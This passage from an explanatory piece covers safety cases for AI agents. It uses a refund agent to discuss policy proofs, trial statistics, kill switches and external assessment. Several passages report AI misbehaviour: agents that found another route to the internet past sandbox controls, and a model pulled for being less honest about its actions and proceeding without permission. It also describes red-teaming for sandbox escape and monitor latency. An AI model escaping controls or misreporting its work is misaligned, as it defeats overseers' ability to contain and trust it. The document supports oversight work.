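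The paper also shows what a path inventory might miss. Besides tools, an MCP server can offer an agent data and ready-made prompts, and can request generated text from the agent's model. OBPE's evaluation didn't cover these three channels or streamed replies. A tool hidden from the agent's list also remains an open path if it still works when the agent calls it.

### What a policy analyser can prove

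A policy analyser can check every request an agent might make, while testers can try only some of them. The analyser does this by translating the policy into a logical formula and using a solver to search for a request that breaks a stated rule. Progent used the same kind of solver to check whether a new policy allowed anything the old one didn't.

OBPE writes its basic permissions in Cedar, a policy language for which such an analyser exists. Here is a simple rule for refunds, with amounts in pence:

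```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount <= 5000 &&
  context.card == resource.paidWith
};
```

The company could ask an analyser to check this property:

`for every permitted refund: 0 < amount ≤ 5000, and the card is the one that paid`

The analyser would find a counterexample, such as an amount of −4000 (minus £40). The policy permits this because it is less than £50, but some payment systems might respond by charging the customer. After the company adds `context.amount > 0`, the analyser finds no counterexample. That amounts to a proof that the policy never permits a refund above £50 or to another card, whatever order, amount or card the agent proposes.

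According to Millstone and colleagues, Cedar's analyser can also find rules that conflict, rules that have no effect, and policies that refuse everything. The analyser needs an accurate description of the data the policy receives. OBPE's public prototype doesn't include one in the right form, so the team didn't run the analysis.

The proof covers the policy's logic, but a bad refund could still happen for other reasons:

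- **The limit is wrong.** If someone types 50000 in both the policy and the property, the analyser will prove that no refund exceeds £500.
- **The facts are wrong.** The connector supplies the amount and the card, and it could confuse pounds with pence.
- **The history is missing.** The rule considers one request at a time, so it can't catch a large refund split into small ones unless the gateway also supplies the total already refunded.
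- **Other software changes the result.** OBPE also edits requests and filters replies, and Cedar's analyser doesn't check those steps.

Policy analysis therefore strongly supports part of one claim in the safety case. Conformance tests are also needed to check that the running gateway enforces the analysed policy, and someone who knows the business has to confirm that £50 is the right limit.

### Three thousand clean trials

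Suppose the company also runs 3,000 test refunds, some with hostile text in the ticket, and none falls outside the grant. Let p be the probability of a violation in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting no violations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

`(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05`

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%`

If the true rate were 0.1%, the company would still see 3,000 clean trials about one time in 20. For other numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate rate that would produce the same odds.

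| Independent trials without a violation | 95% upper bound | Average violations in 100,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Three thousand clean trials are compatible with an average of up to 100 violations per 100,000 runs. The true number may be zero, but the trials can't show that. If one trial had failed, the upper bound would have risen to about 160 per 100,000.

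Trials alone can't show that the risk of very serious harm is low enough. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). Its objective is to keep the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. By the same arithmetic, showing this from experience alone would take about 30 million independent years without such an event.

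The company can count real refunds as well as test refunds, but only if it has records of them. Suppose it finds no violations in 3,000 recorded refunds, but a comparison with the payment system shows that 0.5% of refunds are missing from the gateway's log. All the missing refunds might be violations, so the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

### When trials aren't independent

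The 3,000 trials may tell the company less than their number suggests. Suppose it wrote 100 test requests and ran each one 30 times. If an agent handles a request safely once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add little. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials like this:

`effective trials = total trials / (1 + (repeats − 1) × ρ)`

ρ measures how similar the results of repeated runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide as much information as about 194 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. With ρ = 1, they provide as much as 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

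Even 3,000 different requests don't guarantee that the next 100,000 runs will be like them. The model may change, for example. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often pressed on with a task without asking the user's permission. A company that had tested the older model would have been wrong to assume that the newer one would be at least as careful.

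An agent's tasks also change. If the test requests came from spring orders, most probably involved one item and one card. In December, customers return presents that other people bought, or that someone bought partly with a gift card. "The card that paid for the order" may then refer to two cards or none, and the trials provide no evidence of which the agent or the gateway will choose.

The assumption fails when an attacker writes the tickets. Suppose one phrase makes the payment system misread an amount, and it appears in one ordinary ticket in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 tickets has about a 3% chance of including it. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every ticket they submit, which raises the failure rate for those tickets from almost zero to 100%.

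For this reason, the company shouldn't rest the top claim mainly on counts of how the model behaved. The gateway refuses a £400 refund whichever model proposed it. Testers can also check the gateway with a few well-chosen inputs, such as £50.00, £50.01, zero, a negative amount and a foreign currency. Running the £50.01 test another thousand times would add almost no evidence, because ordinary code should give the same answer each time.

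### Harm observed and harm still possible

Two agents can have identical records and pose very different risks. Suppose three versions of the refund agent have each issued 3,000 refunds without a violation. Each can issue a refund every ten seconds, and staff would take an hour to notice that something was wrong:

| Permissions | Violations observed | Most the agent could pay in an hour without anyone requesting it |
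|---|---|---|
| Any refund up to £50 | 0 | £18,000 |
| Any refund up to £50, with a daily total of £2,000 | 0 | £2,000 |
| One exact grant for each refund that staff request | 0 | £0 |

The last column comes from the permissions and not from the agent's behaviour:

`possible loss = largest refund × refunds possible before someone stops the agent`

Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can complete a task while exceeding the authority its user gave it. They want tests to measure both task success and whether the agent stayed within that authority.

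The possible loss is a better guide to which permissions to remove. It doesn't depend on which model the agent uses or on whether the test cases were realistic. But the figures in the table hold only if the checks work. If an attacker took over the gateway, only the payment system's own limits would still apply.

The agent could also cause harm that doesn't involve refunds. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant with permission to read certain records could process them on its own system or send them to an outside service, but its permission to read them doesn't include permission to share them with that service. If another company hosts the refund agent's model, every ticket the agent reads goes to that company. The refund safety case wouldn't reveal a problem with this, because its top claim is only about refunds.

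### Harm within the grant

An agent can follow every rule and still pay a customer who lied about a broken kettle. The safety case's top claim would still be true, but the company would lose money. Critics could reasonably object that such a safety case proves something narrower than what most people mean by "safe".

The company can respond by adding a separate claim, for instance that mistaken refunds cost no more than £3,000 a month. Suppose the agent issues 3,000 refunds a month, with an average value of £40. Staff check a random sample of 300 and find six mistakes, or 2%:

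`3,000 refunds × 2% × £40 = £2,400 a month`

Sampling suits this claim because deciding whether a customer deserved a refund requires judgement. A sample of 300 leaves some uncertainty, so the company would want several months of results. It could also check a sample of refunds that staff issued. If staff make mistakes on 3% of similar cases, a 2% error rate may be acceptable for the agent.

This works because a mistaken refund has a known cost and the company can absorb it. It works less well when one permitted action could do lasting damage. If the agent emails a customer's address to a violent former partner, a good monthly average doesn't offset the harm. An agent whose job is to change live servers could do almost any damage to them without exceeding its permissions. The company would then need approvals, backups or a narrower job for the agent, and a safety case about permissions would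 provide only a small part of the assurance.

### Limits that are wrong

A policy can be precise and enforced but still wrong. Someone might set the limit for the wrong currency or forget that some orders have two cards. Millstone and colleagues accept this weakness in OBPE, where the gateway enforces whatever limit the owner wrote and a person remains responsible for choosing the right one.

Two checks make mistakes in the policy less likely. Someone other than the policy's author can write the properties for the analyser, so that the same typing error doesn't appear in both. The company can also run last year's refund requests through the new policy and review every request that it permits but a manager refused. A daily cap in the payment system limits the loss if both checks miss a mistake.

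But past requests include only what customers have already asked for, and two people in the same office may share a false belief about how gift cards work. An analyser can't find an intention that nobody wrote down. For refunds, the company can discover the mistake from complaints and correct it at a modest cost, but with more dangerous systems it may not have the chance to correct it.

### Paths that earlier tests missed

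A more capable model may get past controls that stopped an older one. In the Hugging Face case, agents found another way to the internet within about a day of OpenAI restarting its tests. A path inventory that was complete for a weaker model may miss paths that a stronger model can create by finding unknown flaws in software.

This objection is hard to answer, and OpenAI's response is to combine several kinds of protection. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. It also monitors models in case those barriers fail.

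Testing with the strongest available model gives much better evidence than testing with last year's. But as Anderson explained in 1972, a failed attack doesn't show that a system is secure. The next model may also be stronger than any attacker in the test.

Maya's company has an easier problem. Its refund agent doesn't need a cutting-edge model, so the company can choose one with few hacking skills. It can also limit what the agent is able to attack by giving it only one connection, to the gateway, with no tools for running code and no internet access. This makes the claim about paths fairly convincing, although the gateway could still have a flaw.

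### When a safety case expires

The refund agent's safety case applies only to the versions in its scope. Each kind of change affects some claims more than others:

| Change | Claims to check again |
|---|---|
| New model | Paths |
| New agent software | Identity, paths |
| New refund policy | Policy |
| Updated connector or payment system | Policy, enforcement, records |
| New service that the agent can reach | Paths, records |
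| Newly discovered security flaw | Any claim that relies on the affected software |

The policy analysis still holds after a model change, because the policy's logic is the same. The adversarial test results and any figures about mistaken refunds become weaker evidence, since they partly depend on how the model behaves.

A safety case can leave some room for change. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around a model, and for a limited amount of further training. If the system goes beyond either allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. This saves developers from starting again after every small update, but someone has to predict how much a year of improvement will matter.

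OpenAI has begun to tie permission to run agents to safety cases. In November 2026, it announced a system that can track and stop every job on its research infrastructure that uses a model, as described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher links any job that involves agents to an approved safety case.
2. The job gets an ID from Control Room and sends it with each request to a model.
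3. The software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a person has stopped the job, Control Room refuses the request.

Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down. A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to work because the system briefly caches earlier answers. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of this shortcut in 1975. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

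The design resembles the gateway at Maya's company, except that it controls access to the model instead of the payment system. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's other software may keep running after a stop order. OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures for how often it has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms. The link to a safety case shows only that someone approved the case, so its value depends on the quality of the review.

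### Safety cases for frontier models

The refund agent's case is simple partly because the harm is easy to define. Frontier developers want to make similar arguments about models that could cause catastrophes, and safety engineers have criticised their early attempts.

Feakins and colleagues object that many of these attempts start too late. A developer builds a model, tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing terrible. An aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its risks throughout the design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Engineers first identify what could go wrong, then decide how much risk is acceptable, reduce the risks and keep monitoring the system until they retire it. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

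They also discuss a criticism by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks writing safety cases is bad for developers' judgement and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's worry still applies to a team that has to defend its own project. If the refund agent's developers write its safety case the week before launch, they will probably look harder for tests the agent passes than for tests it fails.

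Buhl and colleagues found that other industries also have little research measuring the effect of safety cases, though most practitioners think they help. Some critics believe safety cases create false confidence because few people can write or review them well.

OpenAI has responded to part of this criticism. In August 2026, it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until it had more evidence that the model was behaving as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star"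 and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the proposed review. Another member of the team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report that includes their own estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

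The dissent report is a sensible defence against paper safety. Even a small company could copy it by having the finance manager ask a developer from another team to spend a day trying to show that the refund agent's case is wrong. But everyone in OpenAI's process works for OpenAI, which loses time and money whenever a run stops.

Reviewing a model during training also partly answers the complaint about starting too late. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. Feakins and colleagues might still ask whether separate reviews form one argument about the whole system, since a model that is safe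 in a sandbox without internet access may not be safe with an employee's credentials.

### Who checks the case

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator makes the decision. They suggest that regulators could use safety cases to check whether developers meet legal requirements.

As part of a trial of outside review, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work as "embedded assessors" alongside OpenAI's own researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases and presents the programme as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

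Apollo's part shows how an outsider might test a safety case claim by claim. Over four months, a team of six will assess whether:

- training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls;
- demanding tests fail to make them do so;
- they have never tried it during internal use;
- their recorded reasoning would reveal an attempt.

Like the refund agent's supporting claims, these claims need different kinds of evidence. Training records are relevant to incentives, while the claim about internal use requires complete logs.

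The assessors' access is narrower than OpenAI first suggested. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". But Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help outsiders find what they would otherwise miss. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

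Under the publication rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers should at least be able to see where evidence is missing.

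An auditor of the refund agent would have a similar problem if the company chose all the evidence. The auditor should get the payment system's log directly from the team that runs it, send test requests that the developers haven't seen, and talk privately to the engineers who maintain the gateway. One of them may know about an old payment key that isn't in the path inventory.

No agreed standard sets out what access an embedded assessor should have. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body for frontier AI safety standards by early 2027. That body could write such a standard, but the three companies would then be setting the terms on which outsiders inspect them.
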